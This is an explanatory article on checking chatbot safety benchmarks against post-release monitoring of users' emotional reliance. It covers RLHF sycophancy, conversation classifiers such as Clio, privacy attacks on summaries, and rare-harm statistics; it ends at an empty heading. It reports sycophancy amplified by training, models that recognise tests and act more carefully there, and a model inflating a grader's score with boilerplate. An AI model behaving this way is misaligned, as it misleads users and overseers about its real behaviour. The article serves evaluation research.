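# Monitoring users' wellbeing and dependence after release as a check on AI benchmarks

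## What is measured after release, and why pre-release tests need a check

Post-deployment monitoring measures what a released AI model writes to real users, how they use it and what happens to them. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do much of their safety measurement with pre-release tests, also called offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring rule. Since 2025, some of these tests have covered the psychological risk that people come to rely on a chatbot in ways that damage the rest of their lives. But a developer can train a model until it passes a test, and a model that passes may still behave badly with real users. Researchers therefore compare test scores with evidence from production traffic (real users' conversations with a released model) and from surveys and trials of users. Researchers don't yet know whether, or under what conditions, that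 evidence is harder to game than the tests.

### How preference training works

A chatbot starts out as a language model that predicts text. To make an assistant of it, developers collect comparisons: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such picks they fit a preference model, also called a reward model, which gives every answer a number, its reward. The gap between two rewards predicts how often people would choose one answer over the other. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the formula is

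P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

Raters split evenly between two answers with equal rewards, and about 73% pick the higher answer when it leads by one point. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce high-reward answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

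One known side effect is sycophancy, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes as telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true and helpful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how a small bias among raters can grow into a larger one in the chatbot. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales, where β is how strongly the developer optimises for reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time, and the preference model scores agreement one point above correction. The trained model then agrees 54% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. This can happen even if no rater wanted a flattering chatbot. In the paper's experiments, such reward gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration tested. The proofs concern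 agreement with false beliefs, so applying the result to emotional attachment is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

On average, raters are less biased towards agreement than this account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), graded answers in three public sets of human comparisons and counted agreement as sycophantic only where the context called for correction. In a set that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In Community Alignment, a set with annotators from five countries, the two figures were almost equal. The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the topics closest to emotional support,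 raters on the public voting site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The pressure towards flattery therefore depends on whom a developer asks and about what, and optimisation can still amplify it on the prompts where it exists.

Even better-chosen raters would judge an answer within minutes, without seeing what happens over the following month. After a quarrel with a friend, most of us would rather hear that we were right, and an answer that says so may well win the comparison. If that answer also makes a reconciliation less likely, the comparison doesn't record the harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the difficulty as a gap between what users want in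 the moment and what they say they want after time to reflect.

### Reliance, problematic use, loneliness and influence

Emotional reliance, which questionnaires usually call emotional dependence, means turning to a chatbot for emotional support in a way that crowds out relationships, obligations or wellbeing. The crowding out is essential to the definition. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) likewise separates healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the rest of a person's life. Problematic use is compulsive use that the person finds hard to control or that disrupts daily life, and it need not be emotional. Loneliness is the painful sense of having less or poorer company than one wants. It differs from being alone, and it can be a cause of chatbot use as well as a result.

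Harmful influence is an effect of the chatbot on a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions that damages the user or that the user would reject on reflection. This definition is based on the effect because the chatbot's method is hard to judge. Bengio and colleagues note that experts distinguish manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness, from persuasion by honest argument, but disagree about how to tell them apart in practice. A reader of a transcript can at best rate the conversation's potential to distort a person's judgement or actions, which researchers call disempowerment potential.

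None of these is the same as heavy use. A translator may use a chatbot for eight hours a day and stop without difficulty. Someone else may talk to one for half an hour each night and, because of it, stop returning a sister's calls. Time spent is easy to measure and somewhat informative, since Bengio and colleagues report that signs of emotional dependence go with high use. They also report that people with existing vulnerabilities tend to use AI more heavily, so the distress may come before the heavy use.

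The evidence on harm is thin and mixed. Bengio and colleagues reviewed studies of AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for emotional company. Some studies associate heavy use with more loneliness and less human contact, some find that chatbots relieve loneliness, and some find no measurable effect on dependence or social health. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition. Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or messages with a given feature in a given period. The best-known prevalence figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With the 700 million weekly users that Bengio and colleagues cite, 0.15% is about a million people.

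### What a pre-release test looks like

In an invented example, a user writes, "I cancelled on my sister again. Talking to you is easier, and you never get annoyed with me. Can this just be our evening thing?" A bad answer would be, "I'd love that. I'm always here, and you don't need people who make you feel guilty." The assistant would be accepting the role of substitute and criticizing the sister. In a good answer, the assistant would be warm about the conversation, decline to replace the sister, ask what has made seeing her hard lately, and perhaps suggest sending her a short message tonight.

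To score the test, the developer gives each answer and a written policy to a second language model, the grader, which marks the answer as a pass or a fail. The score is the share of answers that pass. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports emotional reliance scores of 0.507 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and 0.976 for the October version. The metric, "not_unsafe", checks only that an answer contains nothing the policy forbids, so a flat "I'm sorry to hear that" would presumably pass alongside the good answer above. The line between good and bad answers is also less clear than a pass or fail suggests. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge answers in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

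The tests have since become more elaborate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a set of test results from August, includes conversations in which another model plays a difficult user and adapts to each reply. The score for these conversations is the share of all the chatbot's messages that comply with policy. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) called its main measure the "safe completion rate", but the company still chose the prompts for their difficulty.

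### Three weaknesses

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, lists three weaknesses of pre-release testing: narrow coverage, unrepresentative prompts and evaluation awareness.

Pre-release tests have narrow coverage because someone has to think of a failure before writing a prompt for it. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks that their makers had defined in advance. Tests can also leave out the circumstances that trigger a failure. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Chatbots often have such information about their regular users, and a test that doesn't include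 it will miss its effect. Bengio and colleagues cite another case, in which models fine-tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating incorrect beliefs, while their benchmark scores hardly changed.

The test prompts are deliberately unrepresentative. OpenAI builds its emotional-reliance test around cases that earlier models handled badly, because models would soon score almost perfectly on easy cases and the test would reveal nothing further. This is a sensible way to find faults, but a 2.4% failure rate on the test is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails its users, as OpenAI warns. To get closer to real exposure, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in a category by how common that category is in real conversations. In their worked example, a model refuses 97.8% of harmful self-harm prompts and 95.1% of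 hateful ones. Because hateful requests are also almost three times as common, the estimated exposure is roughly 7 per 100,000 queries for hateful requests and 1 per 100,000 for self-harm. The method assumes that test prompts are about as hard as real ones within each category, which is not true when prompts are chosen to make models fail.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.2 classified conversations as tests or real use. It labelled real traffic as a test 5.4% of the time and traditional test sets almost 100% of the time. The traditional sets included SWE-Bench, a collection of software tasks, so the contrast may be smaller for conversations about loneliness. OpenAI also notes that it draws many of its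 own tests from real traffic. Tests with invented prompts or simulated users are more vulnerable to evaluation awareness. A model that recognised such a test and answered with special care would score higher than its behaviour in ordinary conversations warrants.

### Goodhart's law

All three weaknesses matter more because developers act on the scores as well as looking at them. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Suppose a call centre finds that its best staff finish calls quickly, and starts paying bonuses for short calls. Some staff shorten their calls by becoming more efficient, but others do it by hanging up on customers with complicated problems. Call length was a fair proxy, or measurable stand-in, for good service before the bonus, but it no longer is afterwards.

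A preference model is a proxy for what is good for the user, and an emotional-reliance score is a proxy for how the chatbot treats people who are becoming attached to it. OpenAI uses the same detailed guides to good and bad answers to teach its models and to track their performance. That is a reasonable way to build a product, and the score's rise from 0.507 to 0.976 may be mostly real improvement. But a model could also raise its score by adding a sentence about friends and family to every reply, if the grader's policy treats that sentence as a sign of a good answer, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed to the rise.

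A second measurement can check a pre-release test if it is a held-out signal, meaning that nobody has used it to train models or to choose among them. Measurements from real use are attractive candidates because they involve real people in ordinary circumstances, but Goodhart's law also applies to them. For example, once developers train on users' thumbs-up ratings, those ratings become a target like any other.

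### Model behaviour, user behaviour and user outcome

Monitoring can observe three things, which are often mistaken for one another. Model behaviour is what the chatbot writes, measured for instance by the share of its replies to attached users that break the developer's policy. User behaviour is what people do, such as how long they stay, how often they return, and whether they write that they prefer the chatbot to their friends. Developers measure both at scale with conversation classifiers, which are language models prompted to label a message or conversation, for example as showing emotional reliance. User outcome is how the person fares in terms of loneliness, sleep, time with other people or the quality of decisions. Transcripts contain at most hints of this, so researchers generally have to ask users, as OpenAI and MIT did in their joint study of ChatGPT and emotional wellbeing.

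A chatbot's replies, a person's use of it and that person's wellbeing can vary independently. A recent widower might talk to a chatbot for two hours every night. Its replies may be faultless and regularly encourage him to see his children, yet he may still stop seeing them. Or the conversations may help him through a bad winter, after which he uses it less. A classifier run on the replies would give the same result in both cases, and for months so would a count of his hours. OpenAI's 0.15% figure measures user behaviour, based on signs in what people type, and doesn't show how many of those million people are worse off.

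Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, make this argument more generally, drawing on 28 cases of AI in use in fields such as education and healthcare. They argue that most evaluation describes a model's outputs, when what matters is the change in a person's ability to reach their goals. They define that change as the person's capability after using the system minus either their capability before it or what they could do unaided at the same time. This difference is hard to measure because it requires a baseline or a comparison group, and people who agree to be followed long enough for a change to show.

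Official guidance does not yet make this distinction. NIST, the US standards agency, calls post-deployment monitoring crucial and defines it to include everything from incident tracking to field studies. Its 2026 report sorts monitoring into six categories. In ExecutiveGov's summary, "human factors" covers how users interact with a system and whether they find it useful, and "societal impact" covers large-scale consequences. Whether an individual user is better or worse off after a year falls somewhere between the two, and data on this question are the scarcest. The main gaps in the field that Bengio and colleagues list include outside researchers' limited access to real conversations and the small number of studies that have followed users over time.

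## Analysing conversations without people reading them

Developers hold millions of real conversations with their chatbots. Having staff read them would be intrusive, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and no team could keep up with the volume. Developers therefore have language models read the conversations and show staff only the models' output. Anthropic's Clio and OpenAI's EmoClassifiersV1 are two designs published in enough detail to follow step by step. Clio groups a large set of conversations and produces a written description of each group, while EmoClassifiersV1 assigns a set of labels to each conversation.

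The invented user who cancelled on her sister can serve as a test case for both. Suppose her name is Marta, she works nights at a hospital in Duluth, and she spends most of the conversation on a cover letter for a new job. Near the end she sends the message about her sister and their "evening thing", and gets the bad answer, which includes the line about people who make her feel guilty.

### Clio

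*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a pipeline that starts by extracting "facets", or attributes, from each conversation. A simple program counts some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, receives the transcript and a question, such as what the user's overall request was. It is instructed to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. For Marta, it might write that the user wanted help with a cover letter for a hospital job and some company in the evenings, and it should omit her name and Duluth.

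Another model then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. Marta's summary would probably be grouped with others about cover letters. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity they could run without forming a separate cluster.

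Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives 50 summaries from the cluster and the 50 closest from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description that distinguish the two sets. A final prompt, the privacy auditor, scores the description from 1 (identifies a person or a very small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes clusters that score below 3. Claude also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a few dozen broad themes and work down to thousands of narrow ones. For the cluster containing Marta's conversation, the analyst might see a title such as "Help write job applications in healthcare", with the cluster's size and mix of languages. At 2024 prices, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

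The auditor checks for identifying details, regardless of how sensitive the subject is. An example in its prompt gives a discussion of severe suicidal thoughts a 5. Research on wellbeing depends on this choice, because an auditor that also screened out sensitive subjects would delete the clusters that matter most.

Clio's main attraction is that it can find problems nobody thought to look for, which pre-release tests are bad at. Tamkin and colleagues used it, for instance, to look for mistakes in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers were flagging combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons as harmful, but only 31% of the conversations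 in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

Clio's results still depend on what the analyst asks about each conversation. A summary of Marta's request would omit the chatbot's reply, so the line about people who make her feel guilty would be lost at the first step. To study such replies, an analyst would have to add a facet for them, and would then be looking for something specific after all.

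### Clio's accuracy and privacy tests

Anthropic's reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations with several topics sometimes left out part of the user's request. They usually kept the more harmful requests, but they could omit Marta's wish for evening company, which doesn't look harmful and takes up little of the transcript. The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

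To test the whole pipeline, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set about unethical subjects, such as drug manufacture, its accuracy was 84%. Because Claude wrote these conversations from a list of topics, most presumably stayed on one topic, while real conversations change topic more. The tests also mainly measured how well Clio identified topics, but a sign of emotional reliance may be a single remark in a conversation about something else.

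To test privacy, Anthropic ran the auditor on a sample of real conversations (5,000 according to the paper's text, 25,000 according to its list of runs). About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information (a score of 1 or 2), compared with about 1.5% of the individual summaries. Nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower. The auditor correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details.

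These results are good, but Anthropic measured privacy with the same auditor that Clio uses as its last filter, so the measurement would miss any identifying detail that the filter tends to miss.

### EmoClassifiersV1

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) chose in advance what to look for. Their EmoClassifiersV1 consists of 25 prompts, each with one question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five top-level classifiers judge the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 look for narrower signs: 12 in the user's messages, six in the chatbot's, and two in a message and its reply together.

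Each narrow classifier is linked to one or more top-level classifiers and runs only if at least one of them returns a yes. Otherwise, the system records a no without checking. This saves a great deal of computing because most conversations have little emotional content. However, when a top-level classifier wrongly returns a no, the system also misses every narrower sign that depends on it.

Suppose the classifier for potential dependence returns a yes for Marta's conversation. Among the narrower classifiers, "Prefer Chatbot" checks whether the user would rather discuss emotional matters with the chatbot than with people, and its prompt includes an example very close to what she wrote. "Eagerness for Future Interactions" would probably flag her remark about the evening. On the chatbot's side, "Expression of Desire" might flag "I'd love that". The worst part of the reply, the dig at her sister,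 is harder to classify. The nearest published prompt is "Demands", which covers neediness, clinginess and dependence, and it might or might not flag the remark.

The researchers get only a row of labels, such as "yes" for potential dependence, "yes" for prefers chatbot and "no" for pet name. OpenAI did not store the text for the study, and no person read it. The labels record the remark that Clio would probably have lost, but only because someone had written a classifier for it.

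The validation is much less thorough than Clio's. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and give no accuracy figures. They acknowledge that the classifiers make mistakes, present the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of use, and cite consistent survey answers as further support. This makes the labels believable on average but doesn't show how often a single label is wrong. A second version has 53 classifiers, with alternative wordings for each question and a validation set for each classifier, but OpenAI ran it only on conversations from its trial. The prompts for both versions are public, so others can test them.

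### Length, language and context

In the trial, the narrow classifiers ran on every message, and one positive message was enough to flag the whole conversation. Longer conversations were therefore more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages, independently of one another, it will flag about 10% of conversations with ten ordinary messages (1 − 0.99^10) and 63% of those with 100. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional than light users even if their messages were no different.

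Phang and colleagues tried a correction. Suppose a conversation has N messages, of which m are positive, and a standard conversation has K messages. The corrected score is the chance that a random draw of K messages contains at least one of the positive ones:

score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. (Conversations shorter than K keep their original score of 0 or 1.) With K = 10, one positive message out of 100 gives a score of 0.10, and five give 0.42. After the correction the heaviest users scored relatively lower, but the overall pattern across light and heavy users was similar, so false alarms in long conversations don't seem to explain it all. The correction has a cost of its own, because it can't tell a false alarm from a real disclosure that someone makes once. Marta's remark, if it were the only positive message out of 100,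 would also shrink to 0.10. Outside the appendix, Phang and colleagues generally report uncorrected scores.

For production traffic, OpenAI used a variant that judged the whole conversation in a single query, so the rule that any message can trigger a flag applies only to the trial. Flag rates from the trial and from production traffic are therefore not directly comparable. Length can still affect the production results, because a long conversation offers more chances for a real sign to appear and a model may overlook one sentence in a long transcript. Length also affected some runs of Clio, in which Anthropic sampled Claude's replies and then looked up the conversations they came from, making long conversations more likely to enter the sample.

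OpenAI also analysed only conversations in English, and its closer look at heavy users included only the roughly 6,000 who had more than 80% of their conversations in English. The study therefore can't show how people become attached to a chatbot in Japanese or Portuguese. A preliminary comparison included typed conversations, but the main study of production traffic covered only Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The classifiers used text transcripts of those conversations, so they couldn't detect a flat or tearful voice.

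Models also misread context. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a model summarising conversations can invent details, take slang literally or miss sarcasm. Models can also mistake fiction for real feelings, since a user writing a love story with a chatbot may type many declarations of love. The EmoClassifiersV1 prompts include an instruction to disregard stories the user wants help with, but role-play in which the user plays a character is harder to separate from sincere talk.

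Perhaps the most serious limit is that both designs analyse each conversation separately. Marta's "again" is the only hint that this has happened before. If she cancels on her sister every week for three months and mentions it once, each conversation looks harmless or mildly worrying, even though the repeated cancellations are harmful.

### Newer detectors of relational risk

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish a worrying way of relying on a chatbot from the harm that may result. The study used chats donated for research by adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Its term "emotional overreliance" is close to what OpenAI calls emotional reliance, and covers 14 behaviours, such as deferring to the chatbot's judgement on emotional matters. A separate list covers 35 relational harms, such as loss of autonomy or distress. Coders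 could record a harm only if the conversation tied it to the chatbot, so grief that a user already had before coming to the app didn't count. Overreliance was much more common than visible harm, which is a reason not to treat a flag for one as evidence of the other.

Because the donors had consented, people could read these transcripts, and three to five coders labelled each one. Their median agreement on the overreliance behaviours was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The classifiers can therefore be tested against human labels, and the testing is far more open than that of EmoClassifiersV1. Nguyen and colleagues then prompted three open models to detect each behaviour from a message and up to five turns on either side. They ran the models on their own machines to protect the donors. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up passed their threshold for satisfactory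 detection.

The two failures were "no need to talk to others" and "compulsive return", which no set-up detected. The coders had found only five examples of the first and one of the second, too few to test the models fairly. But withdrawal from other people and compulsive use are what separate emotional reliance and problematic use from ordinary attachment, so the detectors have not been fairly tested on the signs that matter most.

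The successful results also overstate how well the method would work in real use. Nguyen and colleagues tried some two dozen set-ups and reported the best one for each behaviour on the same data, which inflates the results. One in five examples in their test sets was positive, but fewer than one in ten user messages in the full collection showed any of the 14 behaviours, so a larger share of flags would be false alarms in real use. They had also removed 41 transcripts of pure role-play by hand, which a developer with millions of conversations couldn't do.

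### Linking labels to a person

Attaching each label to a user identifier, as OpenAI did with its internal labels, partly overcomes the limits of looking at single conversations. Linked labels can distinguish 1,000 people with one flagged conversation each from ten people with 100 each, which a total count can't. To track change, Phang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the daily share of flagged conversations for each heavy user and each classifier. The slope shows whether the sign is becoming more or less frequent. If one in ten of Marta's conversations had a flag in January and six in ten in March, the slope would show the increase. The identifier also let OpenAI compare people's labels with their survey answers. These methods don't explain why a person changed, since a bereavement and a change in the model could produce the same slope.

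The drawback is that the data now describe individual users. Even a table that contains no conversation text can record that an account showed signs of loneliness and dependence on certain dates, and an insurer or estranged spouse might want that information. OpenAI reduced the risk by not linking the identifier to any other information about the user, but this policy protects people only as long as the company follows it and keeps the table secure.

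Clio's ordinary output avoids the problem because it contains only groups, but this also means it can't follow anyone over time. For safety enforcement, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. In both companies, then, seeing what happens to a particular user means giving up the protection of aggregation and relying on access rules.

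### Leaks from summaries

Aggregated summaries can still reveal personal details. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, clustered them, and checked whether the strings appeared in the cluster summaries. When the summaries quoted example conversations, they leaked a planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Publishing only clusters of at least 25 conversations and deleting text that matched known patterns eliminated the leaks, and cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. This slightly overstates the protection, because the deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings. They would not catch a description such as "the only midwife on the island". Clio's summaries don't quote users, so the result applies more to careless imitations of Clio than to Clio itself.

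*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) presents a stronger challenge by deliberately attacking Clio's protections. The researchers used a local copy of Clio, with synthetic medical chats mixed into real public ones. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover that person's medical history from the published summaries in up to 65% of cases, and when the attack gave an answer, it was almost never wrong. The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew. Automated auditing failed to catch major leaks, which supports the concern about using one model as both filter and measure.

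How far this threatens the live system is disputed. According to Annamalai and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged the risk when they reported it and is exploring better filtering and tighter access. They also report that in August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and that an outside audit for the pilot did not identify any user. They object that the audit didn't consider an attacker like theirs, and that wider access gives more people the opportunity and motive to attack. Opening the data to outsiders makes the results more credible but also puts users at greater risk, which is a problem for anyone who wants independent checks on developers.

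### Differential privacy

Clio's protections rest on models following instructions, and nobody can prove that they always will. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Take two sets of conversations that are identical except that one includes a certain conversation and the other doesn't. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any such pair x and x′ and any set of possible outputs E,

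P(M(x) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in E) + δ.

With a small ε and a tiny δ, the published result would have been almost as likely without the conversation, so nobody can learn much about the conversation from the result, whatever else they know. The probabilities with and without the conversation differ by a factor of at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 at ε = 1.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that groups and summarises conversations as Clio does, but under this guarantee. It embeds the conversations, then finds cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds random noise. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords, from a fixed list of about 200, for each conversation in a sample. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another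 model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords alone. Because this second model never receives the conversations, it can't reveal one, even if it fails to follow its instructions.

The privacy guarantee removes a lot of detail from the summaries. Liu and colleagues measured the share of topics in ordinary summaries that also appeared in the private ones. It was 0.907 without noise, 0.723 at their weakest privacy setting and 0.078 at their strongest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. They suspect that the private clustering systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, though they can't tell which. Small clusters, such as emotional reliance on a general-purpose chatbot, are an obvious candidate.

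Even the strongest setting is fairly weak in absolute terms. Its total ε is 5, including the choice of the keyword list, and e^5 is about 148. The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night for three months contributes about 90 conversations, and the bound on ε for all of them together is about 90 times larger. This kind of guarantee therefore gives the least protection to the people a study of dependence is about. Liu and colleagues name protection for whole users as an open problem.

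A plain count can be kept private with far less loss of accuracy. Mehta suggests that in especially sensitive areas organisations should consider publishing only statistics, without summaries. If a developer publishes how many of a million users had at least one flagged conversation in a given month, each person changes the count by at most one, however often they chat. At ε = 1, the noise added by the standard method would therefore shift a true count of 1,500 by no more than three in over 95% of cases. The published figure would be almost exact, and that release would protect all of a user's conversations together. Each new monthly figure weakens the guarantee, and the noise does not protect the labels that the developer keeps. Even so, privacy is a weak reason for a developer to withhold the prevalence figure.

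## Estimating how often rare harms occur

In October 2025, OpenAI published prevalence estimates for three kinds of problems among ChatGPT users, all far below 1%. At rates this low, the choice of unit or a small classifier error can change the estimate severalfold, and even a very large sample may be too small to show whether the rate has changed.

### Users, messages and weeks

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
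|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The user figure for attachment is five times the message figure, though both describe the same behaviour. If one worrying message is enough to count a user, that person's other messages, about recipes or spreadsheets, still enlarge the total against which OpenAI counts messages. The two rates are related by

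share of messages = share of users × (flagged messages per flagged user ÷ messages per average user).

For attachment, the ratio in brackets is 0.03 / 0.15, or 0.2. If the average user sent 20 messages a week, flagged users would send an average of four worrying messages each, perhaps because most sent one or two and a few sent dozens. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI's user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The rows can't be added up either, since some users appear in more than one.

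The period matters as much as the unit. OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% for signs of attachment could correspond to a yearly share of anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed signs every week, to 7.8%, if a completely different group did each week. The low end would mean a small group in lasting difficulty, and the high end would mean a fairly common experience that passes.

Head counts also depend on the size of the service. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026, and 0.15% of that would be about 1.35 million people. This assumes the share hadn't changed since October, because the update contains no new prevalence estimate.

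### False positives

A classifier's sensitivity, which engineers call recall, is the share of real cases that it flags. Its specificity is the share of everyone else that it leaves unflagged. If 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are emotionally reliant, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, which would be very good for something so hard to define, will flag 1,350 of them. It will also flag 0.5% of the other 998,500 users, or about 4,990 people. In total, it will flag 0.63% of users, more than four times the true share, and only 21% of the flags will be correct.

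OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and compares its task to testing for a rare disease. It says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards from the flags. If p is the true prevalence, Se the sensitivity, Sp the specificity and q the share flagged, then

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p),

and solving for p gives the corrected estimate:

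p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, (0.00634 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) gives back 0.0015, or 0.15%.

The correction works only if the developer knows the specificity very precisely. If the true specificity were 99.5% but the developer believed it was 99.6%, the corrected estimate would be 0.26%. If the developer believed it was 99.4%, the estimate would be 0.04%. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point takes human labels for about 19,000 ordinary users, and even then the estimate could fall anywhere in this nearly sevenfold range.

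Having people check a sample of the flags is cheaper. If they find that 21% are correct, the true prevalence is the flagged share times 0.21, divided by the sensitivity, which again gives 0.15%. Checking 1,000 flags would give the prevalence to within about 0.02 percentage points, provided the developer knew the sensitivity. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among a very large number of unflagged users. Someone would also have to read the conversations, which developers built their automated systems to avoid.

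OpenAI did not publish error rates with its estimates or say whether it had corrected for errors. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flagged 0.15% of users. The true prevalence would be about 0.06%, and about two-thirds of the flagged users would be false positives. If instead the classifier raised no false alarms but found only half the real cases, the true prevalence would be 0.30%. OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that they may change materially. Its estimate of a million attached users is best treated as an order of magnitude.

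Changes in the rate matter more than its level when checking a benchmark, but false positives hide them. If the true rate in the example halved, from 0.15% to 0.075%, the flagged share would fall only from 0.63% to 0.57%. A developer looking only at the flagged share would think that a very successful fix had hardly worked. If a reworded prompt then lowered the classifier's specificity from 99.5% to 99.4%, the flagged share would rise by 0.1 points, more than cancelling the drop. OpenAI warns that its tools will evolve and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones.

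### Sample size

Even a perfect classifier needs a great many users to show a change in something rare. A common rule of thumb for comparing two equal groups is

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²,

where n is the number of people in each group, p the rate and d the absolute difference to be detected. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

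A 10% relative change in a rate of 0.15% is an absolute change of 0.015 percentage points, so d is 0.00015 and n is about 1.07 million users per group. Detecting a halving of the rate takes about 43,000 users per group, because n is inversely proportional to the square of d. False positives increase the number needed, and detecting the 10% change with the imperfect classifier from the example would take about 5.6 million users per group.

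OpenAI has enough users for such comparisons, but outside researchers generally don't. Among 1,000 ordinary users in a trial, one or two would be expected to show signs of heightened attachment in a given week, so a trial of that size has to measure something that varies across all participants, such as scores on a loneliness questionnaire.

The formula also assumes that observations are independent, which is roughly true of users but not of messages. A hundred messages that one person sends on the night of a breakup are closer to one observation than to a hundred, so a harm rate calculated per message is less certain than it would be if the messages were independent.

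Finding out whether a behaviour occurs at all takes a smaller sample than estimating how often it occurs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a behaviour found in 0.003% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000. (The chance of seeing none is 0.99997^100,000, or about 5%.) But a single sighting gives little information about the rate, and an auditor may overlook it. When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 sampled items, they assumed their audit would reliably catch only those appearing at least ten times.

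### Companionship on Claude

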